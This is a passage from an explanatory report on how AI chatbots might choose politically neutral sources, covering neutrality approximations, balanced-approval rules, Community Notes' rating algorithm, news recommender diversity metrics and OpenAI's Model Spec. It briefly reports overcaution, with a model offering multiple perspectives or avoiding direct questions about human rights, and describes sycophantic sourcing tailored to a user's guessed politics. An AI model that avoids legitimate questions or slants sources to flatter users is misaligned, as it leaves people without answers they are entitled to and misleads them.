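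The argument succeeds against the idea that neutrality means having no standpoint, but an auditor can still measure how far a list of sources is from a stated standard. Fisher and colleagues largely agree. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. They also mention the opposing view that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

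Their proposals concern AI answers in general. Applied to sources, they would look roughly like this:

| Approximation | What the user would get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer and no links | People may not learn things they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | Links to related facts only | The question goes unanswered, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Links for every reasonable view | Long answers, and someone must define "reasonable" |
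| Output transparency | A possibly one-sided list, labelled as such | The list may persuade people despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | The same links as every other user | No adaptation to personal needs, and the shared list may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | Links that match the user's politics | It reinforces what the user already believes |
| System transparency | A published account of the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
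| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different leanings | Users must know the leanings and compare answers |

Reflective neutrality amounts to sycophantic sourcing, at least when the system guesses the user's politics. It also conflicts with uniform neutrality, so a developer can't adopt both for the same question. Fisher and colleagues value it for the control it gives users, but users can get that control without any guessing by the system if they explicitly ask for one side's sources.

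Reasonable pluralism is the closest of the eight to Overton pluralism, and models seem to follow it, at least in form. When Fisher and colleagues put political opinion questions to GPT-4o, 99.3% of its answers presented several views. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. Even so, presenting several views is clearly much easier than covering all of them, since the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested left out more than half of the views.

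Models can also offer several views when one would be enough. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of perspectives 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. Rewarding models for covering several views on every question would encourage this, so developers should reward it only on questions, or parts of questions, that are contested.

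## Can sources be called neutral when opposing groups both approve?

An even split, accuracy-weighting and due weight all need someone to set a target in advance. Another approach is to ask people on opposing sides what they think of the answer. Under maximum equal approval, the best answer is the one that opposing groups approve of as highly and as equally as possible. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed this as a definition of political neutrality for AI and tested it on 20 disputed issues in the United States.

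### How the rule picks an answer

Suppose two groups disagree about an issue, and s₁ and s₂ are their average approval of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard every answer for which some alternative scores higher with one group and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers make up the Pareto frontier. From any point on the frontier, you can please one group more only by pleasing the other less. The last step is to pick the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

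The table applies this rule to five reading lists on immigration, with invented scores.

| Reading list | Approval from people who want less immigration | Approval from people who want more | On the frontier? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sources against immigration | 0.78 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.33 |
| Strong sources on both sides | 0.70 | 0.66 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Somewhat more sources for immigration | 0.62 | 0.73 | Yes | 0.11 |
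| Weak sources on both sides | 0.60 | 0.64 | No | 0.04 |
| A refusal with no sources | 0.40 | 0.40 | No | 0 |

The list with strong sources on both sides does best. The two groups approve of the refusal equally, but both approve of the list more. Equal approval is therefore not enough, since both groups can be equally annoyed.

If tiny edits to an answer can shift approval by tiny amounts, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval at one point, and any sensible measure of the gap will pick that point. With only a few answers, different measures can disagree. Suppose a sixth list scores 0.65 and 0.67. It would win because its gap is only 0.02, even though it lowers the first group's score by 0.05 and raises the second group's by just 0.01. A rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores would keep the original winner. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025)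 calls this "max-min agreement" and describes it as perhaps the simplest way to rank statements by their appeal across a divide. This rule seems safer for a developer with only a handful of drafts, though the choice made little difference in Stray and colleagues' data.

### Why approval might amount to neutrality

Stray and colleagues base their view of what neutrality is for on conflict mediation, where a neutral mediator keeps the trust of both sides. They would rather have an information source that everyone trusts than rival sources each trusted by only one side. They also take from John Stuart Mill the idea that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which is a reason to include both sides' arguments.

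John Rawls gives a reason to count both sides' approval equally. He asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion debate they would be on would have no reason to favor either.

Critics object that treating unequal groups alike preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule helps minorities because it gives a small group's approval as much weight as a large group's. They add that people often dispute which side is more powerful.

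Someone still has to decide which groups count. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying them from the spread of opinion. If an answer has room for four sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population would be guaranteed a place. They acknowledge that this represents people rather than ideas, so on factual questions it has the same weakness as the popularity criterion in Overton pluralism.

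### What 7,434 Americans approved of

For each issue, the researchers collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it. Five AI models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one, which gave each side a paragraph of the same length between a neutral opening and closing. In total, there were 200 questions and 1,600 answers.

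Participants stated their own positions on four of the issues, read one answer on each, and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers scored strong disagreement as 0, a neutral response as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. These are the average approval scores:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues where it was on the frontier | Share of issues where it was the best equal-approval answer |
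|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

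Grok's average gap was as small as the balanced answer's, but both sides liked its answers less. Its average was also small partly because Grok leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation, and these leans cancelled out.

The scores show only mild approval. An average of 0.68 is a little short of "agree". On every issue at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree". The balanced answer was also compared with only seven others. It was designed to be an even split, so its success is mainly evidence that people accept an even split on two-sided questions of value.

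Each side's approval of the balanced answer was surprisingly close to its approval of an answer that argued its own case, only about 0.06 lower. The drop was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

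The question's wording also mattered. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the average drop from a one-sided answer to the balanced one was 2% or less. People can evidently dislike an answer and still think it fair. Developers measuring neutrality should probably ask about fairness as well as approval, although approval has the advantage of tracking whether people say they trust the AI and would use it again.

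The study provides little evidence about sources because the researchers didn't ask the models for citations, and participants rated whole answers of about 150 words. Missing evidence or citations came up in 10% of the comments on disliked default answers and 12% of those on disliked balanced answers. Only 1% to 2% of the comments on disliked answers mentioned unreliable or biased sources, but participants had no links to criticize.

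### Approval and perceived slant

A year earlier, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had asked people only which party's side an answer favored. They showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments. According to Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), which reprints the study's abstract, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and even many Democrats agreed.

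Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and that xAI, which makes Grok, ranked second for perceived slant. Stray and colleagues found that Grok's average lean was close to zero, but they tested a newer model and used a different measure, so the two results don't show that xAI fixed a slant.

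Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that simply telling a model to be neutral significantly reduced its perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. In one of Harrison's examples, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people saw the answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides.

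A low slant rating is easier to get than high approval from both sides. For example, a refusal may favor neither party, but few people who wanted an answer will approve of it. Stray and colleagues also grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. This matters because most of their participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty didn't fit the left–right divide well. An auditor who sorted people by party would count many Republicans who approve of unions as opponents of them.

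### How Community Notes rewards agreement across a divide

The social network X uses a related rule without asking users about their politics. Its Community Notes program began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

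Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the program infers those points of view from the ratings alone. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the user's leniency, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness apart from anyone's viewpoint. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

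The program looks for the values that make this total as small as possible over all the ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²).

The first part penalizes poor predictions, and the other parts penalize large values. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the program attributes a note's good ratings to shared viewpoint as much as possible. A note gets a high iₙ only if people with different viewpoints like it.

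X shows a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes with values in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses these thresholds.

A made-up example shows the difference from an ordinary vote. Suppose μ is 0.2, every user has average leniency (iᵤ = 0), and each user's viewpoint is either +0.8 or −0.8.

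| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Predicted rating from users at +0.8 | Predicted rating from users at −0.8 | Average if 90% of raters are at +0.8 | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.18 | 0.68 | No |
| Broadly helpful | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.68 | Yes |

When most raters come from one side, the two notes have the same average rating, so a vote couldn't separate them. The program shows only the note that both sides find helpful.

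Early tests had good results. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a supermajority vote. A later survey of the algorithm's notes found a smaller effect, 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. On Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

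But passing this test doesn't mean that both groups approve equally. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans. Wojcik and colleagues' method improved on the supermajority vote by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats, but a large gap remained.

### What Community Notes leaves out

Most Community Notes are never published. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and give an overall publication rate of 10.85%. Researchers have warned that the system works best on topics with broad consensus (Fortune, 2025). *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design* (2025) found that notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were especially likely to go unpublished. X can leave a divisive post without a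 note, but a chatbot that refused to answer whenever the two sides disagreed would be little use on politics.

Since 2022, X has added several checks, such as rejecting notes whose viewpoint score is too far from zero and using separate models for some topics and groups of users. But each of those models still puts viewpoints on one scale. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some notes may have gone unpublished simply because they were less helpful.

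This second division matters for sources because two conservatives may agree about immigration but disagree about whether to believe official statistics. If an auditor puts them in the same group, their average approval won't show that one of them rejects the main source.

AI systems now also write notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 31,464 AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes, and the advantage was larger on political topics (15.8% versus 5.7%). Every AI note included at least one link. AI systems can evidently write sourced text that people with different politics find helpful. But the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because AI and human writers chose different posts to correct, and AI writers could submit notes only on posts they classified as misleading.

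Outsiders can study this because X publishes its code and ratings. Meta and TikTok run similar programs but have not published their algorithms, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). A developer that claimed both sides approved of its sources would need to publish comparable data before anyone could check the claim.

### When one side is harder to please

People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the classic experiment, published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favored the other side.

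If both groups are equally suspicious, their scores fall together and the choice of sources stays the same. If one group is more suspicious, the rule tilts the sources towards it. Suppose x is the share of sources that support group 1's position, and approval follows

s₁ = 0.5 + 0.4x and s₂ = 0.9 − 0.4x.

The scores are equal at x = 0.5, or five sources out of ten. If group 1 distrusts AI and marks every answer down by 0.1, the scores are equal at x = 0.625, so the best list of ten has six sources for group 1 and four for group 2, even though the evidence and arguments haven't changed.

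Stray and colleagues recognized this risk, and their balanced answer still did well, scoring 0.68 and 0.69. But their participants had nothing to gain from exaggerating, unlike partisans who know their ratings will determine what a chatbot cites.

Community Notes partly corrects for harsh raters through the term iᵤ, which accounts for a person's tendency to give low ratings. A developer could adjust approval scores in the same way, but this won't stop an organized attack on one item. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note about a false claim the channel had posted. The note had already earned "helpful" status, and lost it after about a day.

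### Would approval encourage accuracy?

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval from both sides doesn't make an answer true. Both sides may approve of an outdated figure because neither knows it is wrong. An answer can also lose approval for citing a sound study whose findings embarrass one side. Hall made a similar point about his work on slant when he told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions.

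Stray and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that their rule would push AI models to be more factual. They expect people to object when the other side's arguments are misleading, so an answer that included them would lose approval. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about sourcing and interpretation, since people's values affect which sources they find credible. But they studied only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left testing the hypothesis to later research.

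Community Notes gives the hypothesis some support. Notes that appealed across the political divide made people less likely to believe misleading posts. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite research in which the odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.33 times higher if it linked to an external source. Notes that linked to sources highly biased toward either side did worse, so at least some raters pay attention to where a claim comes from.

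There is good reason to doubt that this would work as well for a chatbot's citations. Community Notes raters are volunteers judging a specific correction, while most chatbot users just want an answer, and the results of Miroyan and colleagues suggest that they don't reliably check citations. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

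Opponents are also likely to catch only some kinds of error. A gun-rights supporter may spot a misleading claim about rifles in an argument for gun control. But neither side is likely to notice when a linked report doesn't contain the quoted figure, particularly if the figure sounds plausible to both.

Researchers could test whether approval from opposing groups depends on sound sourcing by showing both groups the same answer with either sound citations or citations that misrepresent their sources. Some of the misrepresentations should favor one side and others neither. If approval falls only when people dislike the conclusion, it reflects political comfort rather than the quality of the sourcing. Until someone runs such a test, developers should check the claims and citations first and use approval only to choose among the answers that pass.

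## How do the standards differ on one worked question?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Does measure M reduce employment?" and the answer has room for ten citations. M and all the figures in this example are invented. The chatbot's search finds 50 sources. Thirty support the answer yes, but only four of those have a good reliability rating. Twenty support no, and 16 of those have a good rating. In a poll, 40% of the public says yes. Of the ten best studies, one finds that M reduces employment and nine find that it doesn't.

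With these numbers, the standards produce different lists of sources. Most of them would produce similar lists if the published material, the public and the best studies all supported the same answer. The last column shows how an auditor using each standard would judge a chatbot that cited three yes sources and seven no sources.

| Standard | Yes | No | Low-rated sources needed | Verdict on a list of 3 yes and 7 no |
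|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the pool | 6 | 4 | 2 | Leans no by 3 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 1 | Leans no by 2 |
| Public opinion | 4 | 6 | 0 | Leans no by 1 |
| Reliable sources only | 2 | 8 | 0 | Leans yes by 1 |
| Strength of evidence | 1 | 9 | 0 | Leans yes by 2 |
| Coverage | At least 1 | At least 1 | 0 | Passes |
| Maximum equal approval | 5 | 5 | 1 | Leans no by 2 |

Matching the pool's ratio of 30 to 20 means citing six yes sources and four no sources. The pool has only four reliable yes sources, so at least two of the six must be low-rated. An even split needs five yes sources, so at least one must be low-rated. A chatbot that drew ten sources at random would cite about six low-rated ones, because 30 of the 50 sources have low ratings.

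The public opinion standard gives four yes citations, which happens to be the number of reliable yes sources. But the poll measures what people believe about M, and they may have got that belief from the 26 low-rated pages.

The reliable sources split four yes to 16 no, or two to eight in a list of ten, while the best studies split one to nine. Repetition could explain the difference, since three of the four yes sources might be newspaper articles about the one study that found job losses. For a factual question, the ratio among the studies is the better guide.

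Coverage rules out only the two lists that omit a view altogether. Nine mixes remain, including one with nine yes citations.

### Equal approval on a question of fact

Suppose testers show three of these lists to people who think M causes job losses (the yes side) and people who think it doesn't (the no side).

| List (yes/no) | Approval from the yes side | Approval from the no side | Gap | Yes side's score ÷ no side's score |
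|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/4 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 1.13 |
| 5/5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2/8 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

No list scores higher than another with both groups, so all three are on the frontier. The even list wins because it has the smallest gap between the two groups' scores. It would also win under the rule that maximizes the lower score, but it has five times as many yes citations as the best studies justify.

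The even list's scores are the averages that Stray and colleagues found for their balanced answer on questions of value, the kind of question they meant the rule for. They also reject the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds. "If there truly are better arguments on one side, they should persuade," they write. An even list about M comes close to hiding such a fact, because readers can't tell from it that nine of the ten best studies agree.

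Stray and colleagues mention a variant in which each side's approval is proportional to the number of people on that side. With 40% of the public on the yes side, the target for the last column is 40/60, or 0.67, and the two-to-eight list is closest. The rule now picks the list nearest to the evidence, but only because the public leans that way. If 60% said yes, the target would be 1.5 and the rule would pick the six-to-four list.

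### Targets from news recommendation

News recommenders, the programs that choose which articles a news site shows each reader, raise the same problem. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) follows the legal scholar Natali Helberger in deriving different targets from different theories of democracy. A participatory recommender reflects how common each view is, which for the M pool means six to four. A deliberative one gives views equal room, which means five to five. A critical one, meant to amplify marginalized voices, inverts the participatory shares to four to six, which is also the public-opinion list, though for unrelated reasons.

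Vrijenhoek and colleagues' liberal model has no target for viewpoints and follows each reader's preferences. If a chatbot guessed those preferences from the user's politics, following them would be sycophantic sourcing. The researchers don't rank their four models, and they leave the choice to each media company.

None of these targets depends on whether a claim is true, so none is designed to find the two-to-eight or one-to-nine list. This matters less for a newspaper's recommender, which chooses from articles that editors have already checked, than for a web search, whose results nobody has checked.

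Another problem is that the participatory target is supposed to reflect society, but the formula takes its shares from the pool of available articles. In the M case, the yes share is 40% in society and 60% in the pool. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *RADio*, a later version of the metrics, that their method won't detect a target that is already skewed. They suggest outside comparisons, such as competitors' output or the parties' shares in government.

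RADio measures how far a list is from its target by

distance = √(H(A) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)),

where P is the target's shares, Q is the list's shares and A is the average of the two. H is a measure of how mixed a set of shares is: multiply each share by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. The distance runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the simpler distance used for the even split, it counts a swapped source more heavily when one view is rare. Citing six yes sources when the target is five gives 0.09, and citing two when the target is one gives 0.12. The simpler measure gives 0.1 for both.

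RADio also gives more weight to items near the top, because readers often stop before the end. A list with equal numbers of yes and no sources can therefore be far from even in what people read. If the five yes sources in such a list come first, they get 78% of the total weight under RADio's default, which weights each item by 1 divided by its rank. With a gentler discount, 1/log₂(rank + 1), they get 65%. RADio prefers the steeper discount for news sites but notes that the gentler one may suit people searching for something specific, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

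*Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) uses no outside target. It treats a ranking as fair if a page's viewpoint doesn't affect its position, and tests this by comparing the mix of views near the top with the mix in the whole ranking. If a search engine sorted the M pool by reliability, 20% of the top 20 results would support yes, compared with 60% of all 50. The test would record a gap of 0.4, even though the engine had only put the more reliable sources first. The test is useful for pages of similar quality, but not for this pool.

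### "Should M be adopted?"

Now suppose the user asks whether the government should adopt M, which would raise pay for most of the workers it covers. Strength of evidence still applies to the claim about jobs, but neither it nor reliability ratings can settle whether higher pay for many people would justify job losses for a few, if there were any.

The existing figures for public opinion and the pool no longer apply, and both standards lose some of their authority. The 40% in the poll said that M costs jobs, but some of them may still support adopting it. The developer would need to run a new poll and re-sort the 50 sources by whether they favor adoption.

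The even split and equal approval are easier to justify here, because people can know the same facts and still disagree. But there may be more than two positions. Some people may want to adopt M, some to try it in one region, some to exempt small firms and some to reject it. Coverage would then require at least four sources instead of two, and an even split would give each position two and a half.

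Suppose the chatbot uses four citations for the effect on jobs and six for the argument about values. One study in ten found job losses, so its proportional share of the four citations is 0.4, which rounds to zero. The answer would leave that finding out unless a coverage rule required it. With that rule, the factual part cites one study that found job losses and three that did not. The answer should then say that only one study in ten found losses, because one citation in four makes the finding look more common than it is.

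If the argument about values has three sources on each side, and sources that report job losses count against M, the whole answer has six sources for M and four against. An auditor who expected five on each side would call the answer slanted, although each part meets its own standard.

### Why the order of the steps matters

A developer could combine the standards by setting a minimum reliability rating, including a source for every view, weighting sources by the type of claim, and comparing the lists that different users get. For the question about jobs, four yes sources and 16 no sources meet the minimum rating. If every view must have a source, a list of ten can then include one to four yes sources, with no sources making up the rest. Weighting by evidence results in one yes source and nine no sources.

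If the developer stopped after coverage, the chatbot could still be sycophantic by citing four yes sources to people who think M costs jobs and one to everyone else. Every list would pass. Comparing lists across users would reveal the difference but not which list was right, so the developer would still need the weighting step.

Changing the order or the way a rule fills empty places changes the result:

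| Rule | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Floor, then coverage, then weight by evidence | 1 yes, 9 no |
| Floor, then even split, then fill empty places from what is left | 4 yes, 6 no |
| Even split chosen without ratings, then floor | 0 or 1 yes, about 4 no |

In the last row, the chatbot picks five sources from each side without looking at ratings, then deletes the low-rated ones. An average of 0.7 yes sources and four no sources survive. No yes source survives 46% of the time, so the floor often undoes the balance.

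The middle row adapts a news recommender described in *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025). The recommender removes articles the reader has already seen, then looks for 20 that match target shares for political parties and emotional tone. If it can't find 20, it shortens the list until the shares fit and fills the remaining places at random. Applied to the reliable M sources with an even target, this method would stop at four "yes" and four "no" sources. No reliable "yes" sources would be left, so the last two places would go to "no" sources, and a developer who had asked for an even split would get the public-opinion list by accident.

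A fixed quota has a similar problem. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) rank documents by relevance, then pass two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document to the model. If the top 20 results don't contain enough of one kind, they search down to rank 50. They designed this quota for controversial questions without a single accepted answer, and it doesn't consider reliability. For ten citations about M, the quota would double and need four yes sources, exactly as many as pass the floor. If the developer applied the floor after the quota, it would remove more than three of the four on average. The M pool also has no neutral sources, so two places would stay empty.

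*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses a softer alternative to a floor, multiplying each document's relevance by a reliability weight. In a test on 120 health documents, this raised the precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The balance between sides depends heavily on the weight given to low-rated sources, though. Suppose all the M sources are equally relevant, reliable ones count as 1, and each side gets places in proportion to its total weight. The yes side then gets 49% of the places if low-rated sources count as 0.5 and 29% if they count as 0.1, compared with 20% under a strict floor.

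Computing limits often determine whether a system checks relevance or credibility first. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes a system for a health misinformation search task that ranks by relevance first, because scoring every document for credibility would have taken too much computing. A chatbot can't rate the whole web for each question either, so it also has to start with some relevance search. But later steps can't recover what too narrow a search misses. *Who Speaks Matters* (2026) describes a system for Italian parliamentary debates that writes a separate passage for each political group, but a group is still missing from the answer if the search finds nothing from it.

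For "Should M be adopted?", the chatbot should sort claims by type before it applies the floor. That way, it can still cite a low-rated magazine for a moral argument but not for its figures on jobs.

The check across users usually comes last, and earlier steps may have hidden a difference by then. The lean that Tang and colleagues measured existed before any relevance filter, both on their news collection and, for five of six retrievers, on queries from Reddit. Two users asking about M might each get one yes source and nine no sources, but one might see the study that found job losses and the other only a newspaper summary of it. Comparing the documents themselves after each step would catch this.

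RADio's fragmentation metric makes a comparison of this kind, measuring how much recommended news stories differ between two randomly chosen users. A measure of political sycophancy should compare users with opposed politics. If half the users get four yes sources and half get one, the lists of opposed users differ by 0.3. Random pairs would average only 0.15, because half would be on the same side.

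## What do AI developers' rules say about sources?

A developer that wants its chatbot to sort claims, drop unreliable pages and give every user the same list of sources has to write rules for those steps. The large developers publish some of their rules, but most of the published rules are about answers in general. Only a few sentences are about sources, and they mix several standards.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules that OpenAI trains its models to follow, though OpenAI admits that the models people use don't yet fully follow them. The October 27, 2025 version covers contested questions under the heading "Assume an objective point of view".

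### OpenAI's two weights

Under OpenAI's rules, a model should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should say that slavery is wrong if a user asks whether it should be legal.

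The exception doesn't settle which disputed cases count as violations. Opponents of abortion say it violates a human right, and opponents of abortion bans say the bans do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want to adjudicate morality, but the company can't entirely avoid doing so if its models have to recognize human rights violations.

For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wanted its models to describe the significant views fairly, cite sources "when appropriate", make the best case for each position, and divide attention among the positions "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

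Acceptance and evidential support are two different weights, and they can conflict. Take the invented measure M, which 40% of the public and one in ten of the best studies say reduces employment. The share of a 600-word answer that goes to that view depends on how a developer combines the two:

| Reading of the rule | Share for "M reduces employment" | Words out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 40% | 240 |
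| Average of the two | 25% | 150 |
| Evidence only | 10% | 60 |
| Acceptance × evidence, rescaled to total 100% | 7% | 41 |

All four readings fit the sentence, and the largest share is nearly six times the smallest. OpenAI didn't rank the weights or explain how to combine them. Its rule for factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority on a question like this one, which is the sensible reading. But a user who asks whether the government should adopt M is asking about both facts and values, so the rule for factual questions covers only part of the answer.

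It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. If experts' acceptance counts, the two weights will usually agree on factual questions, because experts tend to follow the evidence. If the public's acceptance counts, a successful disinformation campaign gets more space for its claims. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, includes the objection that popular opinion would decide how much attention a view gets. Wikipedia's rule of due weight avoids this by using reliable sources instead of polls. OpenAI's section on objectivity mentions "reliable sources" three times but doesn't define them, and the company has no volunteer editors to debate which outlets qualify.

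Evidence can do little to settle a pure question of value, so the space each view gets would depend only on how many people accept it. If 80% of people support assisted dying, its opponents would get a fifth of the answer. That may be too little space to present their strongest arguments, which the same passage calls for.

OpenAI's own example doesn't weight the two sides by public support or by evidence. Its model answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" has 54 words on the benefits and 64 on the drawbacks, followed by a neutral closing sentence. This is nearly even, although American polls usually find majority support for higher taxes on the rich. The answer presents the extra revenue as a fact but attributes the harm to investment to "opponents", which slightly favors the supporters. It cites no evidence on how much money such taxes raise or how many rich people move abroad,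 although researchers have studied both.

### When balance would be false

OpenAI also told its models to avoid "false neutrality" when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes and not call the question complex. The model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user.

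This rule would keep flat-Earth sites out of an answer about the shape of the Earth, but it includes no test for which opposing perspectives are valid.

In another example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI's approved answer is a warm yes. OpenAI rejects an answer that also discusses the nation's failings and marginalized communities, because it implies there is a correct way to celebrate. That seems right for someone who wants reassurance. But if the same person asked what the holiday means to different Americans, leaving out those criticisms would be a mistake.

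OpenAI prohibited its models from steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and counted deliberately withholding important information as lying by omission. A chatbot that quoted only the jobs figure from the Congressional Budget Office's report on the minimum wage could break both rules even if everything it said was true.

OpenAI also argued that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", much as Fisher and colleagues argue that saying nothing helps the stronger side. OpenAI's example is the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The approved answer describes the killings and adds that China keeps them out of newspapers, textbooks and the internet. The example also shows a danger in weighting views by how widely they are accepted, because a model that judged this by what Chinese newspapers print would leave out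 the massacre.

### Who may turn objectivity off?

Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. "Developer", "user" and "guideline" rules rank below those, in that order. Objectivity is a user-level default, so the user or the company that built the app can switch it off with an explicit instruction. A hint in the conversation is enough to override a guideline.

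OpenAI's Model Spec lets a user ask for the case against rent control and get only that. It also lets a company tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that people using the company's app may not know about the instruction. The app could cite ten sources, all from one side, and still comply with the Model Spec, though OpenAI says some forms of intentional deception break its separate usage policies.

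The rules for ChatGPT itself were stricter. Outside companies can build custom versions, but OpenAI told the model not to let their settings introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also promised that personalization in its own consumer products would never override any rule ranked above a guideline. The objectivity rule ranks higher, so ChatGPT shouldn't pick different sources for a user just because it remembers how they vote.

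OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* defends personal settings on the grounds that they change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. That distinction works for tone but less well for sources, because two accurate lists of sources can leave readers knowing different facts.

### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for loaded questions like the one about a faked moon landing.

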